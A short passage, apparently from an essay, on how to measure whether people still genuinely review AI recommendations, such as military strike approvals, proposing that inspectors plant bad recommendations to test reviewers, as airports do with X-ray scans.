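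The most direct evidence of lost control would be decisions that people delegate without review, but national statistics do not track them. Counting human approvals would not be enough. An officer who approved every strike an AI recommended would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding on military AI but might control nothing. If reviewers approve 999 recommendations out of 1,000, the recommendations may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Inspectors could find out by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports already test their staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.
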